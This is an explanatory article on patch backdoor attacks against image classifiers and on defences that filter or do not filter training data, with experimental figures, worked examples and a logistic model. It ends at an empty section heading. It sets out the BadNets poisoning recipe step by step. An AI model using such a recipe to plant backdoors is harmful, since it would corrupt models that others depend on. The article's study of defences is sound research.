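# Patch Backdoors as a Test for Defences That Do Not Filter Training Data

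## What a patch backdoor is and where a defence can act

A backdoor attack interferes with the training of a machine-learning model so that the model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose on inputs that carry a particular signal. A patch backdoor is the simplest kind, and is usually used against an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. The attacker pastes a small visible pattern, called the trigger, on some of the training images and gives those images a wrong label, called the target label. The trained model then answers with the target label whenever the trigger appears. Any training example that the attacker has altered or added is called a poisoned sample.

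Researchers use this attack more than any other to test defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most tests relied on simple visible patches with wrong labels. They call such attacks outdated and ask for subtler ones. This criticism is fair for defences that search the training data for tampered images, since a pasted square with a wrong label is about the easiest thing to find. It is much less clear that the test is easy for defences that don't search the data.

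### The BadNets recipe

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the attack its standard form:

1. Choose a pattern, for example a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner.
2. Pick some training images at random and paste the pattern on copies of them.
3. Give each copy the target label, whatever the picture shows.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the model as usual.
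5. Once the model is in use, show it an image that carries the pattern.

Their first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tried all 90 ways of making a model label one digit as another. The models failed to give the target label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

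Gu and colleagues made the attack look dangerous by testing it on traffic signs. They trained detectors on 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and they labelled the patched stop signs as speed limits. The three resulting models, one for each trigger, read 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model trained without a backdoor, so a buyer who checked only that average would have noticed little. Checking each class would have revealed more, since the model trained with the bomb trigger had 76.3% accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the model without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their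 office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the backdoored model labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues assumed a more powerful attacker than the recipe needs. Theirs was a company that trains the model on a customer's behalf, and in some of the MNIST runs they had to change the step size and the batch size before training converged. Someone who merely supplies data cannot do that. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe the case in which the attacker controls only the data and the victim trains in the ordinary way. In simplified notation, the victim then looks for the model settings θ that minimise

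$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in D_{\text{poison}}} L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *T(x)* is the image *x* with the trigger pasted on it, *t* is the target label, and *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong an answer is. Both sums use the same loss, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes poisoned samples from clean ones, so training fits the poisoned samples for the same reason it fits the others.

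### Measuring the attack

An attacker wants two numbers to be high. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target label:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of test images with } y\neq t \text{ and } f(T(x))=t}{\text{number of test images with } y\neq t}$$

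The condition *y ≠ t* excludes images that already belong to the target class. If they were included, a perfectly accurate, unpoisoned model would score 10% on a test set with ten classes of equal size. Some papers define the rate differently. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages it over the whole test set, and *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) counts only triggered images from one chosen victim class. Two equally effective attacks may therefore have different published rates.

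The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker can tamper with. Most of the experiments relevant to patch backdoors use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000 each. Abad and colleagues found that budgets of 1% and 5% are the most common in the literature, which on CIFAR-10 means 500 and 2,500 images. Guo and colleagues distinguish the poisoned share of the whole training set from the poisoned share of a single class. On CIFAR-10, "10% poisoned" means 5,000 images if it refers to the whole training set and 500 if it refers to one class.

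### Mismatched and consistent labels

The BadNets recipe is a mismatched-label attack, in which a poisoned sample's label contradicts the picture, such as a patched photograph of a cat labelled "truck". In a consistent-label attack, a human would accept the label. The simplest version pastes the pattern only on images that already belong to the target class and changes no labels. Much of the literature calls these "dirty-label" and "clean-label" attacks.

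An attacker may not control the labels. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, gives the example of malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or another outside method determines its label. Wrong labels also look suspicious to a human inspector, which motivated *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019).

Patch backdoors are much weaker when the poisoned images must be correctly labelled. If the picture alone is enough to predict the label, the model can ignore the patch, and *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* found the basic patch attack ineffective under this restriction. Borgnia and colleagues had somewhat more success with a random patch of 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10. Patching 10% of the target class gave a success rate of 45.6%. Patching all of it gave 98.3%, but clean accuracy dropped by almost ten points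 because the model no longer learned what the class looks like without the patch. Such an attack also cannot poison more images than the target class contains, which is 10% of the data on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

An attacker can install a backdoor by changing only the training labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that flipping 3% of the labels on CIFAR-10 installs a backdoor that works on 99.7% of triggered test images and lowers clean accuracy by about three points. This is no longer a patch backdoor, since the attacker pastes nothing on the training images.

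### Four places where a defence can act

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a software benchmark that implements 32 defences, sorts defences by the stage of a model's life cycle at which they act.

Before training, a defender can clean the data by hand or, more usually, with a program. In the common procedure, which Borgnia and colleagues describe, the defender runs every training image through a network, finds the images whose internal representations differ most from the rest of their class, removes or relabels them, and trains a new model from scratch. This needs no trusted data and can work even when the network was itself trained on the poisoned set. Cruder checks, such as counting the images under each label, are less dependable. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) points out that class sizes in real data often differ widely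 even without tampering.

During training, the defender can change the learning procedure. Some methods mix training images together. Others limit how much any single example can change the model and add random noise. Still others split the data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote.

After training, the defender can repair the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "backdoor repair" for methods that modify a trained model, often using a small set of trusted clean data. A typical repair removes the neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that they encode the backdoor, and then trains the model a little further on the trusted data. Such methods suit a user who downloads a finished model and never sees the training set.

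At deployment, the defender can screen the images that users send in. For example, a detector called STRIP blends each incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the model's classification does not change. Blending changes the classification of an ordinary image, but a trigger tends to keep it fixed.

### Filtering and non-filtering defences

The choice of test attack depends on whether the defence tries to identify the poisoned samples. A filtering defence tries to identify them, then removes or relabels them. A non-filtering defence changes the training or the trained model without trying to identify them. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) presents a non-filtering method that exposes the model to artificial poisons throughout training, and stresses that the method does not need to identify the real ones. Detectors at deployment belong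 to neither group, since they examine incoming images and leave the training data and the model unchanged.

This division does not match the four stages, because filters are not always classed as pre-training defences. Wu and colleagues list activation clustering, a classic filter that groups training images by their internal representations, as a pre-training defence in their text and a post-training one in their catalogue. The inconsistency is understandable, because the method trains a model, uses it to find poisoned samples, and then trains again. Abad and colleagues put a close relative, spectral signatures, among the in-training defences. They found that under 5% of the defences they reviewed were pre-training methods, but this figure does not measure how rare filtering is, because filters can be counted under other stages.

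Some training methods include a detection step that is not obvious from their names. Wu and colleagues observe that training-stage defences generally combine detecting poisoned samples with training the model, and all three training-stage defences in their catalogue do so. One of them, Anti-Backdoor Learning, identifies suspect examples by their training loss and then pushes the model away from them. Another splits training into stages, partly without labels. *Mithridates* (2023), a study of what defences require of a working training pipeline, lists a "filter percentage" among the settings this method's users must choose. Both methods therefore count as filtering defences here, and a good score for either against a patch backdoor may show only that the detection step found the patched images.

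A few repair methods raise a similar difficulty. They are non-filtering by definition, because they never examine the training data and instead search the trained model for a small pattern that makes it assign any image to the same class. But such a search is well suited to finding a fixed patch. Abbasi and colleagues judge the older tools of this type effective against reusable patches and poor against triggers that vary with the image.

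### The argument for testing with a patch

A patch backdoor with mismatched labels is generally a weak attack, because a defender who inspects the training data can find and remove the poisoned samples. If nobody inspects the data, the attack is strong and takes little effort, so a defence that does not filter the data should be tested against it.

The attack is "weak" because it does not survive an ordinary search of the data, and "strong" because it has a high success rate on an undefended model with few poisoned samples. The attacker needs to know nothing about the model and only has to paste a pattern and change a label. The claim that the attack does not survive a search applies to ordinary collections of labelled images and has no mathematical guarantee. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without some assumption about the data, a backdoor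 is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs there naturally.

No single work appears to set out the whole argument, so it has to be assembled from several. For the first half, *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) notes that visible patches with wrong labels are easy for a human to spot when inspecting the dataset, and *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), on models that interpret speech, calls mismatched-label poisoning simple and elegant but vulnerable to filtering. For the second half, *Wicked Oddities* (2024) explains that mismatched labels make the attack more effective because the patched images come from other classes, so their own content does not help predict the target label and the model relies on the trigger instead. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that the consistent-label version of the same attack needs more poisoned samples for a similar effect.

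The rule about testing is an inference from these two observations, and it does not appear in two of the papers where one would expect to find it. Geiping and colleagues and Borgnia and colleagues both tried non-filtering training methods against 4-by-4 patches on CIFAR-10, but both pasted the patch only on images of the target class. Geiping and colleagues ran the experiment to find out whether a defence built for faint changes across a whole image would also work against a large change to a few pixels. With 5% of the training data patched, the attack's success rate on their undefended models was about 70% for a noise pattern and 80% for a small logo. These rates are for the consistent-label attack, and patching the same share of the data with mismatched labels would probably have made the attack harder to resist.

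## How inspecting the data exposes mislabelled patched images

If an attacker adds a patch to one corner of a photograph of a cat and changes its label to "truck", the photograph still recognisably shows a cat. A classifier trained on clean images will therefore give "truck" a low probability, and a defender can use such disagreements between the classifier and the labels to choose which training images to inspect.

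### Ranking images by loss

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* tests this idea with a standard classifier trained on only 1,024 clean images. The researchers used it to compute the loss of every image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned with the BadNets recipe. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones. A random 300 would include 0.6 on average (300 × 100 / 50,000).

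This ranking makes inspection by hand practical. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) say that without it a person would probably miss the tampering in a dataset as large and irregular as ImageNet, though they know of no study that measures this. A person using the ranking looks at 300 images and finds about twenty with the same corner pattern and a plainly wrong label. The rest are clean images that a classifier trained on so little data gets wrong.

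Deleting only those twenty would probably not stop the attack, because about 80 poisoned samples would remain and the same paper reports that 75 are enough to install the backdoor. But the trigger is a fixed visible pattern, so a person who has seen it twenty times can search the rest of the data for it, which they could not do if the trigger varied from image to image.

The classifier that computes the loss must be trained on clean data, because a model trained on the poisoned set learns the trigger and soon gives the patched images a low loss. Some training methods use this by isolating the samples that the model learns fastest.

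### Spectral signatures

Without clean data, a defender can fall back on the search for images with unusual internal representations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave an algorithm for it, in which an image's representation is the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from it:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned samples.
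2. Take all the images under one label and compute the representation *R(x)* of each.
3. Subtract the average representation for that label.
4. Find the direction *v* along which the centred representations vary most. (In matrix terms, this is the top right singular vector.)
5. Give each image an outlier score, the square of its distance from the average along *v*.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples that the defender thinks possible.
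7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The score of image *i* is

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar R$ is the average representation for the label.

The method relies on training to make the poisoned samples stand out. The trigger by itself predicts the target label, so the network learns to respond to it strongly, and the patched images move away from the clean ones in the representation. When Tran and colleagues tried the method on raw pixels, it failed, even with the random shifts and flips that would have moved the trigger around switched off. In the representation, adding patched aeroplanes to the "bird" class of CIFAR-10 raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along the main direction, from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second-largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

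Their triggers were single pixels, X shapes and L shapes. In each experiment, they added the trigger to 250 or 500 images from a source class and labelled them as a target class. The added images equalled 5% or 10% of the target class's size. Before filtering, the models gave the target label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered images from the source class. After one round of filtering and retraining, this share was within a percentage point of the rate for a model trained without poisoned samples, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

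The filter worked best on the attacks that the network had learned best. In the main results, it removed every poisoned sample whenever the attack had succeeded on at least 97% of triggered images. It missed the most, 57 out of 250, in the run with the weakest attack, which had succeeded on only 74%. Even with those 57 samples left in the data, the attack succeeded on only 2% of triggered images after retraining.

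The method can discard a lot of clean data. If a defender allows for 500 poisoned samples, the algorithm as written removes 750 images from each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or 7,500 in all, at least 7,000 of them clean. The defender must also guess the number of poisoned samples in advance. The method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code.

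### A worked example

Suppose 100 images share a label and their representation has only one direction of interest. Along this direction, the clean images have a mean of 0 and the poisoned images have a mean of 10, and each group has a standard deviation of 1.

With 5 poisoned images, the overall average is 0.5. A clean image's mean squared distance from this average is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, and a poisoned image's is 1 + 9.5² = 91.25. The poisoned images rank far above the clean ones, so removing the top seven or eight images removes all five poisoned images and two or three clean ones.

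With 50 poisoned images, the average is 5, halfway between the groups. Both groups now have a mean score of 1 + 5² = 26, and the score no longer separates them. In general, if a share *p* of the images is poisoned, the mean scores are

$$\text{clean: } 1+(10p)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{poisoned: } 1+\big(10(1-p)\big)^2$$

| Poisoned images out of 100 | Average | Mean score, clean | Mean score, poisoned |
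|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 91.25 |
| 33 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 45.9 |
| 50 | 5 | 26 | 26 |
| 70 | 7 | 50 | 10 |

In the last row, the clean images have the higher scores, so the filter would remove them and keep the poisoned ones.

These shares are of the images under one label, not of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, if 5% of the whole training set is poisoned, the poisoned images make up about a third of those under the target label. If 20% is poisoned, they make up at least two thirds.

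The method also has difficulty with very few poisoned samples. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups if the distance between their centres satisfies

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the poisoned share of the label, which must be below one half, and σ² is a limit on how widely each group varies in any direction. With σ = 1, a poisoned share of 5% calls for a distance of about 11, and a share of 0.5% for about 35. The condition is sufficient but not necessary: the distance of 10 in the example falls slightly short of it at 5%, and the scores still differ by a factor of 73. The smaller the poisoned group, the less it contributes to the overall variation, and the more likely it is that the main direction reflects some ordinary difference between clean images.

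### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the same observation but sorted the images into groups instead of scoring them. They argued that the wrong label matters because the network recognises the features of a speed limit in a clean speed-limit sign, but gives a patched stop sign the same label because it recognises a stop sign together with a sticker. Since the network must also tell ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed-limit signs, the patched stop signs keep a representation of their own.

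The algorithm has these steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training image, and separate them by label.
3. Reduce each list of activations to about ten numbers. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis for this.
4. Divide the images under each label into two groups with *k*-means, a procedure that puts each image in the group with the nearer centre.
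5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because *k*-means always produces two groups, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether a class was poisoned. The one that takes the least computation is to compare the sizes of the groups. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, with the most uneven split at 70 to 30. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the split was usually 85 to 15. Another is to compute a silhouette score, which measures how distinct the two groups are. Poisoned classes generally scored higher, but two scored only 0.09 and 0.10, while some clean classes reached 0.11.

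The most reliable way was to train a new network without the suspect group and see how it classified those images. The network should mostly give clean images the labels they already carry and patched images the labels of their original classes. For example, when the researchers set aside the poisoned images labelled "0" in MNIST, the new network assigned 90% of them to their original class and only 1% to "0". This also recovers the correct labels, so the defender can relabel the images instead of deleting them. When Chen and colleagues did this for a model trained on data with a third of each class poisoned, its error on a test set that included triggered images fell from over 31% to under 2% for every class they list.

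With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of images in the right group, compared with 58.6% when the same procedure was applied to raw pixels. On a set of American traffic signs, it separated the patched stop signs perfectly. The researchers also suggest showing the user a mosaic of each suspect group. For the poisoned images labelled as speed limits, the mosaic shows stop signs with a sticker, which a person recognises at a glance.

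Clustering does less well on CIFAR-10 than on these easy datasets. Guo and colleagues report that the representations of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images overlap when the trigger is a single pixel. Later comparisons show that clustering still has difficulty when the patch is larger.

### A few missed images can preserve the backdoor

A filter can find nearly all the poisoned samples and still leave the backdoor in place. In *ASSET*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared seven existing detectors with their own on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they measured the share of poisoned samples each detector found, removed the images it flagged, trained a new model on the rest, and measured the attack success rate again.

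With 5% of the training set patched and mislabelled, spectral signatures found 95.6% of the poisoned samples. About 110 of the 2,500 remained, and a model trained on the filtered data still gave the target label to 48.4% of triggered images. Activation clustering found 90.5% of the poisoned samples, which left an attack success rate of 81.3%. It also flagged 40% of the clean images, so clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 76.9%. Pan and colleagues found that even 30 remaining samples can keep the success rate above 30%, and they count a defence as failed if it leaves more than that.

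Two detectors that use a small set of trusted clean images did much better. One is confusion training, which trains a network on the suspect data mixed with clean images given random labels. The random labels prevent the network from learning what ordinary classes look like, but it still learns to link the trigger to the target label. If the network predicts a suspect image's given label, that image is therefore probably poisoned. Confusion training found 99.0% of the patched images and cut the attack's success rate to 3.4%.

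The other is ASSET, the researchers' own method, which needs 1,000 clean images but not their labels. It alternates between training a network to lower a loss on the clean images and training it to raise a loss on images from the suspect training set. Both sets contain clean images, so the two effects roughly cancel for them. Poisoned images undergo only the step that raises the loss, so they end with a high loss and the defender can remove them. When poisoned images are rare, clean images would dominate that step, so ASSET first picks out the most suspicious images and raises the loss only on those. ASSET found 99.5% of the patched images, flagged 0.55% of the clean ones, and cut the attack's success rate to 2.7%.

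The number of poisoned samples affects the filters much as the worked example suggests. When Pan and colleagues patched only 25 images, spectral signatures found none of them. With 10,000 patched images it left 817 in the data, and with 25,000 it left 7,963. Confusion training left 1 of the 25 and 16 of the 10,000, but all of the 25,000. ASSET left at most 17 for every number of patched images they tried.

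Khaddaj and colleagues had even less success with the older filters. They ran four experiments on CIFAR-10 with mismatched labels, patching 1.5% or 5% of the training set, and measured the share of triggered test images that the model classified correctly with and without filtering. In one experiment at 1.5%, the share was 19.9% without a defence, 19.7% after activation clustering and 31.0% after spectral signatures. In both experiments at 5%, it stayed below 14% with either filter. Spectral signatures helped substantially in only one of the four experiments, raising the share from 49.6% to 78.2%.

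Two other filters removed the backdoor in all four experiments. Inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poisoned samples do not help a model classify clean images, restored accuracy on triggered images to between 85% and 86%. Khaddaj and colleagues' own method restored it to between 83% and 85%. Their method looks for the group of images that most influence how the model classifies one another. To estimate this influence, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data for each experiment, so the method takes far more computation than the attack.

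Mislabelled patches are therefore easy to find with some filters but not others. The two classic methods give little support for calling the attack weak at the 5% budget that many papers use. Confusion training, ASSET and inverse self-paced learning give better support, because all three removed the backdoor at that budget. A person can also see the tampering once a ranking puts the patched images at the top.

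A high detection rate also means little unless we know how many images the filter discards. In *UltraClean*, Zhao and Lao (2023) smoothed each training image in two ways and removed the images whose smoothing changed a model's output most. This caught an average of 97.78% of mislabelled poisoned samples across several attacks on CIFAR-10, including patch attacks. However, they removed 30% of the training set, and removing 30% at random would have caught about 30% of the poisoned samples.

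Detection also depends on how the defender trains the network. With 20% of the training data patched, Pan and colleagues found that spectral signatures caught 92% of the poisoned samples when the network was trained from scratch, but 82% when they fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The attack's success rate barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.4%. They explain that pre-training leaves patched and clean images closer together in the representation.

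### Comparing against a clean copy

Esfandiari and colleagues consider a defender who once had a training set known to be clean and wants to know whether someone has since poisoned it. Their test compares a model trained on the clean version with one trained on the suspect version.

For a given image, each model produces a p-value for every possible label. This is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the image fits the proposed one, so a label that suits the image badly gets a low p-value. Labels with p-values above a chosen threshold form the model's prediction set. If the two models' prediction sets have no label in common, the test flags the image. Equivalently, it computes

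$$p_{\cap}(x)=\max_{y}\;\min\big(p_{\text{clean}}(x,y),\;p_{\text{suspect}}(x,y)\big)$$

and flags the image if this value is at or below the threshold. For a patched cat with the target label "truck", the clean model keeps "cat" and rejects "truck", while the backdoored model keeps only "truck". For an ordinary cat, both models keep "cat".

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 7 by 7 pixel patch, using 500 triggered and 500 clean images that neither model had seen in training. With 1% of the data poisoned and a threshold of 0.1, the test missed 1.2% of the triggered images and falsely flagged 1.6% of the clean ones. They report that an earlier detector missed 1.7% and falsely flagged 1.8%. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time, and the test missed 6.2% of the triggered images. Only five images are poisoned at that rate, but the researchers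 appear to have chosen new images to patch in each pass through the data, so the model probably saw many more than five different patched images.

The paper also proves that any effective attack is detectable. The proof uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees how often a prediction set contains the correct label. If the two datasets were independent and both clean, the prediction sets would be disjoint (share no labels) for at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of images, where ε is the threshold, or 19% at ε = 0.1. An effective attack makes the sets disjoint on triggered images, so disjoint sets are evidence of poisoning.

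Much of this result follows from how the paper defines "effective". The definition requires the clean model to reject the target label on a triggered image and the backdoored model to accept no other label, so the two models' prediction sets must be disjoint. The defender also needs the clean version of the data, and someone who has that could train on it instead. The test is more useful for checking later additions or copies than for cleaning a collection that nobody has verified.

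### Attacks that leave less to find

A filter can miss a mislabelled image and find a correctly labelled one. Pan and colleagues' comparison includes two attacks with consistent labels. The older one, from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, makes the patched images harder to recognise so that the model relies on the patch. The other, Narcissus, adds a faint pattern that the attacker has optimised to resemble features of the target class, and needs only 25 poisoned images. The table gives the share of poisoned samples that each detector found, followed by the attack success rate after retraining.

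| Detector | Mislabelled patch (5% poisoned) | Older consistent-label attack (1%) | Narcissus (0.05%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 96.5% | – / 100% | – / 99.7% |
| Spectral signatures | 95.6% / 48.4% | 80.2% / 10.6% | 0% / 99.7% |
| Activation clustering | 90.5% / 81.3% | 91.2% / 4.3% | 0% / 100% |
| Confusion training | 99.0% / 3.4% | 100% / 0.4% | 0% / 100% |
| ASSET | 99.5% / 2.7% | 96.2% / 1.2% | 92.0% / 9.7% |

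Both classic filters left the older consistent-label attack with a lower success rate than the mislabelled patch, but the comparison is not quite fair because the mislabelled attack used five times as many poisoned samples. Narcissus escaped every existing detector except Beatrix, which found 12% of the poisoned samples and left the attack with a success rate of 90.4%.

Mislabelled images can also escape detection if the trigger is subtle. WaNet is an attack that slightly warps the whole image and gives it a wrong label. When 10% of the data was poisoned this way, spectral signatures detected 0.64% of the poisoned samples, while confusion training detected 95.8%. A visible patch is easier to find than some other attacks that use wrong labels, so results for the patch do not generalise to all such attacks.

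*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) shows that an outlier score can perform badly when the labels are consistent. Its poisoned images look like correctly labelled members of the target class and do not visibly carry the patch. The researchers gave the spectral signatures filter an advantage by specifying which class was poisoned. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the filter flagged 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17, so in most cases the poisoned images must have scored as less unusual than the clean ones. Other filters have also failed on visible patches with consistent labels.

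Witches' Brew is a different sort of attack that uses no patch. It makes small changes to correctly labelled training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen test image, which the attacker leaves unaltered. The representations of the poisoned images are distributed much like those of clean images, and in one test outlier detection removed 248 poisoned images, where random removal would be expected to catch 200. Comparison with a clean copy works better. Esfandiari and colleagues trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, and the attack succeeded in 35% of them. Their test missed 9% of the attacked images, with 3% false alarms.

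### Every detector needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues claim that detection needs some assumption about the data or the attack, and they support this with examples rather than a theorem. In one, they pasted hats on photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images tended to classify other images as cats when they added a hat. Photographs of cats in hats could easily occur in a clean dataset, so a detector with access only to the data has no basis for flagging them as an attack.

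Sometimes a feature acts like a backdoor trigger even though no attacker has changed the training data. Adding a small picture of a tennis ball to another image can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 model more likely to predict "deer".

Each filter therefore depends on an assumption that an attack could violate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean images have different representations. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding one more example with the trigger changes the model's output on similar examples more than adding one with any other feature would. This assumption failed in one of their own experiments, where 5% of the data was patched. The model had learned the trigger so thoroughly that further examples made no difference,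 and the trigger stood out only when they used smaller training subsets. An attacker who knows which filter a defender uses can often shape the poisoned samples to evade it.

Two of the more optimistic results may seem to conflict with this argument, but both include an assumption of the kind it requires. Pan and colleagues cite a theorem known as Le Cam's bound, by which the lowest possible error in telling two distributions apart is

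$$\tfrac12\big(1-\lVert P_1-P_2\rVert_{TV}\big)$$

The term on the right is the total variation distance, which is 1 when the distributions do not overlap. In that case a perfect detector exists, although the theorem does not show how to build one. Pan and colleagues state the condition that poisoned images must not occur naturally among the clean ones, which the hats violate. Esfandiari and colleagues' proof makes no assumption about the form of the trigger, but it requires a clean version of the data.

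To detect mislabelled patched images, the defender only has to assume that clean data rarely contains cats labelled "truck" with the same square in the corner. A wrong label alone would not prove an attack, since real datasets contain labelling errors, but there is no reason to expect accidental errors to share a pattern and a target label.

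## Why training without inspection learns the patch

A patched cat image labelled "truck" has a high loss under a clean classifier, which is why ranking the training data by loss reveals it. Ordinary training also changes the model most on examples with high loss, so if nobody inspects the data, the wrong label strengthens the attack.

### The same patch with right and wrong labels

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* compared the two cases on CIFAR-10, using a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white pattern in one corner. When the patched images had wrong labels, 75 of them, or 0.15% of the training set, installed the backdoor. With correct labels, the attack had little effect below 300 images. Even with 1,250 patched images, a quarter of the target class, the attack's success rate was above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

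Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, noted that this claim rested on a single dataset and tested it more widely. They used two networks, two image datasets, square patches 4, 8 and 12 pixels wide, and between 25 and 850 poisoned images. When the poisoned images had wrong labels, 300 of them were enough for a 100% success rate on both datasets. The attack was weaker with correct labels, although larger patches helped. This correct-label attack worked much better on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, where even the 12-pixel patch had little effect. Koffas and colleagues suggest that networks learn the clothing classes so easily that they learn little from the patch.

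Attacks that keep the correct labels have done better in other experiments. When *Wicked Oddities* patched 250, 500 and 1,000 randomly chosen images of the target class, the success rates on one network were 31%, 45% and 78%. On a second network, 250 images gave 63%. Correctly labelled patches can therefore work, but they usually need several times as many images as mislabelled ones, and the number depends on the network, the patch and the data.

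### A logistic example

A model with a single adjustable trigger weight shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the model only decides whether an image is a truck, and "truck" is the target label. For an image with the trigger, its score (logit) for "truck" is *c + w*, where *c* comes from the content of the picture and *w* is the weight the model gives to the trigger. The model converts this score into a probability with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the loss for an image labelled "truck" is −log σ(c + w). One step of gradient descent on that image raises *w* in proportion to

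$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=1-\sigma(c+w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c+w}}$$

This is the probability that the model still gives to "not a truck". An image therefore changes *w* a lot while the model gets its label wrong, and hardly at all once the model gets it right.

Before the model has learned the trigger, the trigger weight *w* is 0. A patched cat labelled "truck" might then have a logit of −4, because its content counts against the label, and contribute 0.98 to the gradient on *w*. A patched truck with the same label might have a logit of +4 and contribute 0.018, about 55 times less. Together, 75 such mislabelled images would contribute about 74, and 1,250 such correctly labelled ones about 22.

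At test time the attacker shows the model a cat with the trigger. The logit for "truck" is −4 from the cat plus *w* from the trigger, so the model predicts "truck" only if *w* is above 4.

| Trigger weight *w* | Push from a mislabelled image | Push from a correctly labelled image | Probability of "truck" for a triggered test cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.0025 | 0.119 |
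| 4 | 0.500 | 0.0003 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.00005 | 0.881 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.000006 | 0.982 |

In every row, the push from a mislabelled image and the probability in the last column add up to 1. A patched cat labelled "truck" requires the same wrong prediction in training that the attacker will want at test time, so the push fades only as the attack begins to work. Correctly labelled images never require a wrong prediction. Their loss is only 0.018 before the model has learned anything about the trigger, so training can reduce it by at most that amount.

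The initial ratio of 55 understates the difference, because the push from a correctly labelled image shrinks as *w* grows. If *c* stays fixed and the steps are small, the training time that *n* images need to raise the weight from 0 to *w* is proportional to

$$\frac{w+e^{c}\,(e^{w}-1)}{n}$$

For *w* = 4, the numerator is about 5 when *c* = −4 and about 2,930 when *c* = +4. By this measure, learning the patch takes about 35 times as long from 1,250 correctly labelled images as from 75 mislabelled ones.

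In a real network, *c* changes during training because the model learns to recognise trucks while it learns the trigger. At first it recognises neither, and patched images push equally hard with either label. The gap opens as the model learns the content. This would explain the Fashion-MNIST result, where a network soon recognises the clothes and the correctly labelled images stop pushing.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) points out that a stronger trigger in training makes the poisoned samples easier to classify, which can reduce their influence on the model. Suppose, in the same example, that the trigger has double strength in training but normal strength at test time. The mislabelled images then reach a logit of +4 when *w* is only 4, and after that they barely change *w*. A triggered test cat has a logit of 0 at that point, so the model gives both classes equal probability.

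### Harder images make correct labels work

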